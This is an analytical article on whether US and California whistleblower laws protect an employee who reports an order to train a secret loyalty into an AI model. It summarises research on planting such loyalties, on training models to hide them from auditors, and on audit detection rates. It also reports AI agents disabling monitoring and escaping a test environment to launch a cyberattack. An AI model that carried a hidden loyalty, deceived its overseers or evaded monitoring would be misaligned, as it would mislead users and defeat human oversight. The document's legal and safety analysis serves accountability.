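# Whether whistleblower laws protect disclosure of covert manipulation of AI models

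## What is a hidden loyalty in an AI model, and what does a whistleblower law protect?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing. In the core case, an employee who is dismissed for telling the authorities that the employer is breaking the law can claim compensation or the old job back. Many such laws apply to one industry or one kind of wrong, such as railway safety, food processing or securities fraud. Most of their drafters never considered that the leaders of an AI company could order staff to train a model that secretly favours those leaders, their products or their politics. An engineer who objected would want to know, before telling anyone, whether the law would protect them.

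A hidden loyalty is an AI model's trained disposition to favour a person, company or cause, which the model's makers conceal from its users and the public. Researchers more often write of a "secret loyalty", a slightly narrower idea. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines it as a disposition that somebody caused on purpose, that advances the interests of a specific actor (the "principal"), and that the model's operators, auditors and users don't know about. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, lists an executive at an AI company among the possible principals, alongside hostile states. If a company publishes a rule telling its assistant to recommend the company's own products, the assistant's loyalty is open, because customers and regulators can see and criticise it. xAI called it unintended when its Grok 4 model consulted Elon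 Musk's views before answering some political questions, and if it was an accident, it was not a secret loyalty.

### How training could produce one

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, staff supply sample answers, people or other models score the new model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies openly use post-training to make a model polite or have it refuse dangerous requests, but it works equally well for instilling a preference that the company would rather not admit. If the people who choose the examples and set the scoring consistently prefer answers that suit the owner, the model's answers will move in that direction.

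The result is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and is not written down as a rule. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) compare this with ordinary software in *AI Integrity*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Security tools can flag an altered line of code, but poisoned training data changes what a model has learned and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system.

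Experiments support the worry, with some qualifications. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models of modest size to favour one politician. They found that questioning the models from outside revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and little even then. Checking the training data did pick out suspicious examples.

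Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, a larger test that covers more kinds of behaviour. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Further training taught the models not to confess when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat user's access, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts.

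Allowing ten guesses makes the test generous, since an auditor who is right about one accusation in ten has not proved much. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so the figures are a poor guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 could find. Detection also seems to be improving. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had first screened 13 models and excluded six that did not display their planted behaviour clearly enough, so the result covers only the plainer cases. The method also involves further training of the suspect model, which requires more access than a chat window gives.

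### Why an insider may be the only witness

Finding a bias is easier than finding out why it is there. A journalist might ask an assistant a thousand shopping questions and show that it recommends its owner's products more often than chance would explain. The company could reply that its products happen to be good, or that the pre-training text mentioned them often. Only the people who received the instruction, prepared the data or designed the scoring know whether that reply is true. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues more generally that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks.

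The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* observes that every institution now able to evaluate frontier models for the US government belongs to the executive branch, and that no independent third party audits the models for hidden loyalties. The foundation thinks the executive branch has good reason to catch a model that favours its own developer, but worries more about one that favours the executive branch.

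*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay of May 2026, is more optimistic about detection. It estimates that there are perhaps 25 high-priority principals, including the heads of AI companies, so auditors could test for loyalty to each by name. Customers could also compare models from several companies, because rivals' models are unlikely to share the same hidden loyalty. A company could also monitor what its staff ask its internal AI systems to do.

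These arguments are good against a rogue employee or a foreign agent, but much weaker when the order comes from the top. The essay is mainly about company leadership and state actors, partly because senior executives can get around security and monitoring requirements. The staff who would read the logs work for the person who gave the order. Comparing models from different companies would still be possible, but it shows only that two models differ, not why. Testing by name helped only modestly in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. Someone other than an insider could probably detect some hidden loyalties, but an insider is likely to be the only witness to the order.

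### One order in three versions

Suppose the chief executive of a large frontier developer in California tells an engineer on the post-training team to give the company's next model a hidden loyalty and keep it secret. SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The company sells its model in the European Union and to the US government. The engineer reports the order, and the company retaliates, which can mean dismissal, demotion, threats, a lawsuit or some other harm because of the report.

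The example of a government customer is realistic. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. It also notes that the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies that year. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as everyone else.

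What the chief executive wants the model to do makes a great deal of difference in law, so the order comes in three versions.

A model with a hidden commercial loyalty steers users to its owner's products. If someone asks for the best accounting program, its answer lists the owner's program first and gives more space to competitors' faults than to that program's own.

In the political version, the model slants its answers towards the owner's politics. For example, a legislative assistant who asks for a summary of a tax bill gets one that reads well and looks accurate but puts the arguments the owner likes first and gives them the most space.

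In the command version, the model secretly obeys the chief executive against the interests of its users and customers. The foundation gives a fitting example, in which a model working on intelligence material could be "blind" to anything that would incriminate the actor it favours.

The three versions are probably not equally hard to discover. In AuditBench, the agent reliably recognised self-promotion through ordinary conversation, so a crude form of the commercial version would likely be discovered. Banerjee and Aarne rate systematic ideological bias as the least concerning form of subversion because standard evaluations can find it fairly easily, although a small slant across many answers could still influence many people. The most concerning form on their scale is a model that schemes for its principal across many kinds of situations without a trigger, but they judged that current models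 lacked the awareness and agency for it. A command version could be much simpler. A model that serves the chief executive only in a few rare circumstances resembles the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger have already produced, and outside testers would have few chances to see it act.

### Five questions about any whistleblower law

Whether a given law helps the engineer depends on whom it covers, what the report may be about, what the engineer must believe, who may receive the report, and what remedy it provides for retaliation. A report that meets the law's conditions on subject, belief and recipient is a protected disclosure. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, shows that US federal laws vary a good deal on nearly all of these points.

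Whistleblower laws usually cover current and former employees, and some also cover job applicants, interns or volunteers. They often leave out contractors, which is a serious gap in AI, where outside workers may produce or rate training examples. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared the new AI statutes and bills for the OnLabor blog, points out that a law may also cover only part of a company's own workforce. Protection could therefore depend as much on the engineer's job description as on the order.

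A whistleblower law protects a disclosure only if its subject falls within a category the law names, such as a violation of law, fraud on a government contract or a danger to public safety. This requirement causes most of the difficulty with hidden loyalties.

Most of these laws require the reporter to have some form of reasonable belief, meaning good grounds for the report even if it later proves mistaken. The wording varies by statute, and the Illinois law, for instance, uses the phrase "good faith belief". An engineer with a written order to deceive users can easily meet this requirement, but it is harder for one whose manager only asked for "better" answers about the company's products.

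A whistleblower can report internally, to a manager or compliance office; externally, to a public authority; or publicly, to the press or the general public. Some laws protect only reports to particular recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general, while others also protect public disclosure. Internal reporting is awkward when the chief executive ordered the manipulation, because the compliance office may answer to that executive.

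Whistleblower laws provide remedies only after retaliation has happened. A whistleblower who proves retaliation may get the job back, lost pay and legal costs, but has to bring a claim first. The deadline ranges from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Some laws allow a jury trial and others only an administrative hearing. The Whistleblower Protection Act requires proof only that the report contributed to the reprisal, while other laws require more. Protection also tends to be limited to the employment relationship. The Ombuds guide warns that an employer may open an investigation to discredit the whistleblower, refer the person for prosecution on a false pretext or sue for defamation, and that the laws generally don't cover these tactics. It advises anyone considering a report to consult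 a whistleblower attorney.

### Illegality and danger

Some whistleblower laws protect only employees who report a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. Others also protect employees who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a rule. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of any violation of law and of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, according to *Whistleblower Protections* (2026). But it applies to people who work for the federal government, and the engineer works for a company.

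Private employees in general have no equivalent. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, wrote in August that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law, that private-sector protections generally attach to specific forms of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of legal violations. They name New York as the exception. Illinois seems to be another, since *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a statute there that covers dangers to public health or safety. Some industries have their own rules. Railway workers, for example, may report hazardous conditions, but the technology industry has no dedicated federal statute. An engineer whom no statute covers may still sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that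 state courts developed, but LawAI cautions that the outcome is hard to predict because it depends heavily on how the court reads the facts.

Debate about AI whistleblowers has mostly concerned the lack of protection for people who disclose dangers that may not be illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with an imaginary company whose new model will plan devastating cyberattacks after a little manipulation. The company releases it anyway, with safeguards that its own staff think are useless, and publicly misstates its test results. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until then nobody could be confident that the company had broken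 the law, and an employee who warned the government in confidence might have no recourse if fired.

A hidden loyalty often presents the opposite problem. The commercial version threatens nobody's life, so a law about danger to public safety would do little for the engineer. But a company that sells an apparently impartial assistant and secretly rigs its advice may well be deceiving its customers unlawfully. The command version could be both a fraud on the customer and, where the customer is a military or intelligence agency, a danger to national security. The political version is the hardest to place, because a slanted summary of a tax bill is not a danger in the sense these laws use, and it is far from obvious which rule it breaks.

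The first question for a private-sector engineer is therefore usually whether the order breaks any law. Where a reasonable belief is enough, the engineer need not prove the breach but must still identify a law that the order could plausibly violate. Laws that might apply are mainly in consumer protection, securities regulation, government contracting and European rules on AI and online platforms.

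## Does California's SB 53 protect someone who reports an order to implant one?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the California statute closest to the engineer's situation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its whistleblower provisions, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. They protect certain employees who report that their company endangers the public through a catastrophic risk or has broken the Act's transparency rules. A commercial or political loyalty almost certainly would not create a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. The command version might, depending on what the model can do and where customers use it. An engineer could report a breach of the transparency rules in any of the three versions, but much would depend on what the company has published about its safety practices.

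### Which companies and employees the Act covers

Computing that a post-training team uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large frontier developer. That list relied on public information, and the Act does not require anyone to publish a computing total. Anthropic expected to be included. Its letter, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), said SB 53 would govern systems "built by frontier AI developers like Anthropic". The real list was probably longer in January and has probably grown since.

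Working for such a company is not enough. Section 1107.1 protects a "covered employee", and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition: an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death, injury or loss of property;
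- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

LawAI thinks the definition of a covered employee could extend to anyone with some responsibility for information security, since guarding the weights addresses the risk of their theft. It could also cover only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. A post-training engineer who trains models to refuse help with weapons and cyberattacks has a good claim to be covered, while one who adjusts the model's tone and formatting has a much weaker claim. Courts must construe the Act liberally, which favours the engineer, but no court appears to have ruled on the point.

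The company's own notices may help show that an employee is covered. Every frontier developer must inform its covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a yearly written notice, which they must acknowledge. If the company sent the yearly notice to its post-training team, it would struggle to argue later that the team was not covered. A posted notice would be much weaker evidence of coverage.

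Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, still protects employees outside the Act's definition of "covered employee" when they report a violation of the Act. But only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law.

### What the amendments of September 2025 removed

Legislators deliberately narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections late in drafting, and the final text covers only employees in safety roles. In June 2025, a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Early drafts largely did so, and also covered board members and corporate officers. San Francisco Public Press compared the versions and found that dozens of lines changed between 2 and 5 September.

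The removal of contractors from section 1107.1's protection matters particularly for hidden loyalties, because a contractor who rates sample answers may be the first to notice that the rating instructions always favour the owner's products. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are an employee. Outside testers are worse off. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a non-disclosure agreement can stop testers from taking their findings to a regulator, even when the developer ignores those findings.

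Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. He defended the result as a balance between those worries and public safety. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had objected to any special whistleblower rules for AI. They argued that existing law, which protects reports of illegal acts, was clearer for employers. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

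The Assembly committee listed other cuts. Legislators dropped independent audits of developers, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited several kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm.

The Public Press misread the enacted text when it concluded from that last change that employees have protection only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe. The definition of a critical safety incident determines who counts as a covered employee and what the company must report to the state. It does not restrict what covered employees may report, so they can warn of a danger before it has hurt anybody.

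### The definition of catastrophic risk

To report a danger under section 1107.1, the engineer must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The model must threaten to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, and all the harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must be doing one of the following:

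- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The political version doesn't meet the definition, because slanting a summary of a tax bill is not among the listed conduct. The resulting vote might cost taxpayers well over a billion dollars, but the definition covers only losses from that conduct. Legislators had heard of the danger, since the Assembly committee's analysis quoted a warning that people who control powerful AI systems may use them to "suppress dissent, spread propaganda and disinformation".

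The commercial version could only fall under theft, which the Act says includes "theft by false pretense". In California, that crime means, roughly, persuading a victim to hand over property by making a false statement with intent to defraud. Ranking the owner's accounting program first is usually a matter of opinion, though a model trained to invent faults in rival programs would come closer to fraud.

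Even if the steering amounted to theft and each customer lost $20, more than 50 million customers would have to lose it in a single incident. LawAI raises the same difficulty about deaths that occur at different times and in different ways. The engineer could argue that the model's release was the single incident. But the definition refers to an incident in which the model does the stealing, and the model would make each bad recommendation in a separate conversation. Falls in rivals' share prices would not count towards the total, because section 1107.2 excludes lost equity value.

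Even if the theft exceeds a billion dollars, section 1107.1 might still not protect the report. A catastrophic risk can consist entirely of property loss, but the section protects a report only if the risk creates a danger to public health or safety. Selling people overpriced software endangers neither, unless a court took "public safety" to include safety from fraud.

### Does an executive's order count as human oversight?

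The definition covers theft and cyberattacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI reads this as excluding any crime that a human directs the model to commit, however large. On that reading, the engineer's claim would fail because the chief executive gave the order.

LawAI's reading makes sense when a person tells a model to break into a network and watches it do so. It is less convincing for a hidden loyalty. The definition refers to supervision of the model's conduct and does not mention orders. The chief executive gives the order months before release, and afterwards nobody reviews what the model does in a particular conversation. According to the Assembly committee, the definition addresses what models can do "with minimal or no human prompting". Once a model has been trained to have the loyalty, the person who ordered it need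 not prompt the model again.

The company would reply that it had supervised the crime, in the relevant sense, by designing it into its product. Courts could reasonably rule either way. The question would matter most for a command model built to attack customers' networks or empty their accounts, because the commercial version fails on other grounds.

### Can a model that obeys its chief executive evade control?

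The command version's best argument rests on the words "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". If a defence agency tells the model to report every anomaly in its records, and the model omits those that would embarrass the chief executive, then the agency, as the user, has lost control of the model without knowing it. Because of the word "or", evading the user's control should be enough, even if the developer remains fully in charge.

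The company would answer that no model is completely under its users' control. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and if overriding a user's wishes were evasion, ordinary safety training would qualify. The company could add that "evading" suggests something a model does unprompted, whereas this model does what its maker intended. Most of the examples of lost control in the committee's analysis do involve unprompted behavior, such as a model that tried to cheat at chess by hacking its opponent.

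However, "evade" usually means to escape by some kind of trick, which describes a model with a hidden loyalty that pretends to follow its customer better than one that openly refuses. The Act's findings, in AGORA's copy of the enacted text (*California SB 53*, 2025), also name both malicious uses and malfunctions as sources of catastrophic risk, which weakens the claim that legislators were thinking only of models that go wrong by accident.

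Whether the model also evades its developer's control depends on who the developer is. Under the Act, the frontier developer is the "person" that trains the model, which here means the company, not its chief executive. If the board approved the plan, the company has the control it wanted. If the chief executive acted without the board's knowledge, the engineer can argue that the model is under an officer's control and no longer the company's. But courts normally treat a chief executive's acts as the company's own, with a narrow exception for officers who have entirely abandoned the company's interests. That exception probably would not cover a chief executive who meant the model's loyalty to benefit the company as well.

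This helps only if the evasion could cause harm on the scale the Act requires. A secretly loyal model with access to weapons systems or a bank's payment network might cause that much harm, but one that drafts office memos probably could not. The engineer must also point to a specific danger, which may be difficult if the order is vague. The executive may simply want a model that will obey, with no particular disaster in mind. LawAI worries that the difficulty of estimating harm will discourage reports, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify.

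Two further clauses matter if the developer sells to the US government. The Act excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, but a chief executive's secret control of an agency's model is not government activity, so the exclusion should not apply. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a classified contract barred the engineer from describing the system to state officials, the company could use this clause against a report to California's Attorney General. A report to a federal authority would be less likely to conflict with the contract.

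### Breaches of the transparency rules

A covered employee may also report that the company has violated the Act's transparency chapter, even if the violation doesn't threaten life or property. The chapter's main duties appear in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties", and which governance practices ensure that staff follow the procedures.

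These two requirements are the closest thing in SB 53 to a rule against hidden loyalties. Suppose the framework promises that two senior staff members will approve every change to an unreleased model's weights. A chief executive who tells one engineer to secretly train in a preference breaks that promise, whether the preference is for a product, a political party or the executive. The engineer could then report a broken procedure without having to estimate deaths or losses.

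The weakness is that the company writes its own framework. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks, so a vague framework would give the engineer little to rely on. The company might also argue that its chief executive can authorise any change, but that defence would fail if the framework named the people who had to approve one. A better defence would be that the framework covers catastrophic risk, not a bias towards the company's accounting software, though this would be much less persuasive for the command version.

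The Act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. If the company released the command model with a report that its tests had found no concealed objectives, it might well have misled the public about a catastrophic risk. The same statement about the commercial model would be just as false, but it would not concern a catastrophic risk. If the order bypassed the framework's controls, a claim to have followed the framework would be false in any version.

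The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Even if the staff who drafted the report knew nothing about the order, the company probably could not use this exception, because courts generally attribute a senior officer's knowledge to the company. LawAI considers the ban a real advance because it lets employees correct their company's public safety claims for the first time, though only by going to the authorities.

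The engineer might also rely on the requirement that a frontier developer publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must include the model's intended uses, whether or not they relate to catastrophic risk. If the company built its assistant partly to sell its own software or promote its owner's politics, the report arguably omits an intended use. A court could easily reject this argument by holding that "uses" means what customers are supposed to do with the model, not what the owner hopes to gain.

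The timing of the report also matters. Section 1107.1 protects a report that the company "has violated" the transparency chapter. When the order is given, the company may not yet have published anything false or released the model. It could breach its existing framework before then, but perhaps only once someone alters the weights without the required approval. An engineer who refuses and reports immediately may therefore have a weaker claim than a colleague who carries out the order and then reports it.

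### Could the model's deception be a reportable incident?

A frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. If a hidden loyalty fits that description, the company violates the law by not reporting it, and the engineer may report that violation.

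Ordinarily, nobody at the company wants the deception. For example, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Here the chief executive ordered the deception, so it is hard to argue that the model deceives the developer. But the monitoring belongs to the company, and the model has learned to mislead the safety staff who run it. As with evasion of control, the engineer's argument is stronger if the board knew nothing.

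The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which excludes manipulation for commercial or political ends. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it, and a safety team would be most likely to discover it there.

### Recipients and remedies

Section 1107.1 (FindLaw) protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. The section doesn't protect reports to journalists or the public. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This probably makes little difference, since the federal Attorney General is a federal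 authority. More importantly, neither Luskin nor LawAI is sure whether a member of Congress counts as one.

The state exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. LawAI cautions that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law. An engineer who reported a lawful but dangerous command model might be protected from dismissal and still see nothing done about the model.

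If the company retaliates, the engineer can sue. The engineer has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other harm, but does not have to show that it was the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

The engineer can also ask a court for an injunction before trial. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether refusing the injunction would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, but it does not prevent the company from disciplining the engineer for unrelated conduct.

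A successful plaintiff may recover attorney's fees. Luskin criticises the section for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and for leaving arbitration agreements in force. LawAI believes existing Labor Code remedies apply, including damages. Section 1107.1 adds its remedies to those in other state laws, so an engineer who reported an illegal order could also claim under the general statute. Uncertainty about remedies would matter most to someone who reported a catastrophic risk that broke no law and who had no other statute to rely on.

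The Act also forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. In 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that departing staff stood to lose all their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 does not mention such clawbacks, though a court might treat one as retaliation or as a contract that prevents disclosure. The fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation, is small compared with the equity at stake. A large developer that publishes a false safety statement, by contrast, risks a fine of up to $1 million.

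### The Act in its first year

No retaliation case under section 1107.1 appears to have become public in 2026. California's main legal action against an AI developer that year was Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. It concerned an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither is a claim under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law allows suits over practices that break other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could still support that claim.

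The state also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive, which OpenAI disputes, and no court has tested the allegations. A ruling on the deception claim could show how California judges treat false safety claims by an AI company, but it would not settle whether a hidden loyalty is a catastrophic risk. The case also illustrates the value of an insider, because the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

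Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53, and the Legislature does not seem to have amended its whistleblower sections since. In 2026 it passed a separate law to protect people who report misconduct by attorneys. That law covers contractors, vendors and clients, according to National Law Review's *California’s 2027 Employment Laws* (2026), so it includes the kind of outside worker whom legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

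From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports each year, which should show whether anyone has used the new protection. By that date, the Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Act does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

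## Do general state whistleblower laws cover it as consumer deception?

California's general whistleblower law usually covers it, and protects far more people than SB 53 does. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers employees in any job who report a suspected breach of almost any law, so the engineer need not belong to a safety team or show that the model endangers anyone. Whether the order breaks a law depends mainly on consumer protection rules, which forbid a company to mislead its customers but do not always require it to disclose what it has done. If the company has publicly promised an impartial model, the engineer has a good case in all three versions. If it has promised nothing, the engineer's case in the political version is doubtful.

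### Reporting the order under section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that their information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The permitted recipients are much the same as under SB 53, except that they include any government agency.

The leading case began with an order similar to the engineer's. Wallen Lawson, who looked after sales of PPG's paint in Lowe's stores, said his manager had told him to deliberately tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that Lowe's would sell it off cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court settled what each side must prove but did not decide whether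 the scheme was illegal. SB 53 later adopted the court's rule, which puts the heavier burden of proof on the employer.

Since 2024, the law has also presumed retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut this. An employee who wins can recover damages, legal fees, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. These remedies are clearer than those in SB 53.

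A report to the person who gave the order is also protected. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub worker complained to the owner that he had not paid her. He fired her and threatened to contact the immigration authorities. The Court of Appeal thought she had disclosed nothing because the owner already knew, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. An engineer who tells the chief executive that the order would deceive customers has therefore already made a protected report.

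The engineer also does not have to name the right statute at the time. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a prosecutor had urged his superiors to drop a murder case without saying which law they would break by pursuing it, and the Court of Appeal let his claim go ahead. But the employee must be reporting a suspected violation, not just a bad decision. *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012) excluded debatable differences of opinion about policy. "I don't like the politics we are training into this model" could easily count as a difference of opinion, but "We told customers it was neutral, and this makes that untrue" would count as reporting a suspected violation.

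The company might distance itself from the chief executive and argue that it broke no law itself, but that probably wouldn't defeat the claim. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S.* (2015), the Court of Appeal upheld a verdict for a dental office employee who had reported a colleague's theft to the police.

### Refusing to carry it out

The engineer could also refuse to take part, since Section 1102.5 separately forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to participate in an activity that "would result in" a violation. That wording matters because a refusal necessarily comes before the act. An early report could meet the same objection as under SB 53, that nobody has violated anything yet.

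The refuser is worse off in another respect. The Court of Appeal held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the refused activity must be one that would actually break the law, which is a legal question for the judge. Someone who only refuses may therefore lose on facts that would protect a reporter who reasonably but mistakenly believed the activity was illegal. An engineer who refuses and also tells a manager why can bring both claims, and each largely makes up for the other's weakness.

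In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a man to sue his employer for firing him after he refused to help fix petrol prices. The engineer could add a similar claim, which might allow punitive damages.

Section 1102.5 protects only employees, so it does not cover contractors. However, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves otherwise under a fairly strict test, so some of the people who rate a model's answers may qualify as employees.

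### When a hidden bias counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, still follows its 1983 policy statement on deception. Under that statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do (FTC, 1983). The company's motive is irrelevant, so, as Sayyed (2026) notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, a company cannot excuse deception by saying that it steered its model for political, reputational or compliance reasons.

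California has three overlapping statutes of its own:

- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the company did not intend to. It is unlawful if it breaks another statute, including section 5.
- The False Advertising Law prohibits untrue or misleading statements made to sell goods or services, if the seller knew or should have known that they were untrue or misleading.
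- The Consumers Legal Remedies Act lists forbidden sales practices. They include claiming that a product has characteristics or benefits it lacks, and disparaging a competitor's product through false or misleading statements of fact.

The last of these is the narrowest. It protects only individuals who buy or lease for personal or household use, which leaves out business customers and probably people who use a free assistant. Judges have also disagreed about whether software is a "good" or "service" at all. Private plaintiffs can sue under the other two only if they have lost money or property, and only the FTC can enforce section 5. These limits don't prevent the engineer from relying on these laws, because section 1102.5 protects the report of a violation whether or not the engineer or any customer could sue over it.

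### A broken promise of neutrality

The engineer has the best chance if the company has told the public something specific that the order makes false. Sayyed, who is critical of the FTC's wider ambitions in this area, accepts that ordinary deception law applies unchanged to express, falsifiable claims about what an AI system can do. The FTC presumes that such claims are material.

In the commercial version, a statement that the assistant "does not favour our own products" would be enough for a deception claim. The FTC has pursued similar conduct. In 2020 it reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The site had told readers that its rankings were objective, while companies paid for better places in them. A 2024 FTC rule against fake reviews also prohibits a business from misrepresenting that a website or entity it controls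 gives independent opinions about a category of products that includes its own. Whether a chatbot counts as such an entity is an open question, but the rule plainly targets the same kind of deception.

Vague political promises are harder to enforce. When the conservative group PragerU sued over YouTube's treatment of its videos, the federal appeals court for California held in *Prager University v. Google* (2020) that YouTube's statements about its commitment to free speech were opinion, not false advertising. In 2004 the FTC's chairman rejected a petition against Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency could not evaluate the slogan without evaluating Fox's news coverage. A company that calls its model "truth-seeking" could expect similar treatment. Sayyed classes such taglines as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable customer takes literally.

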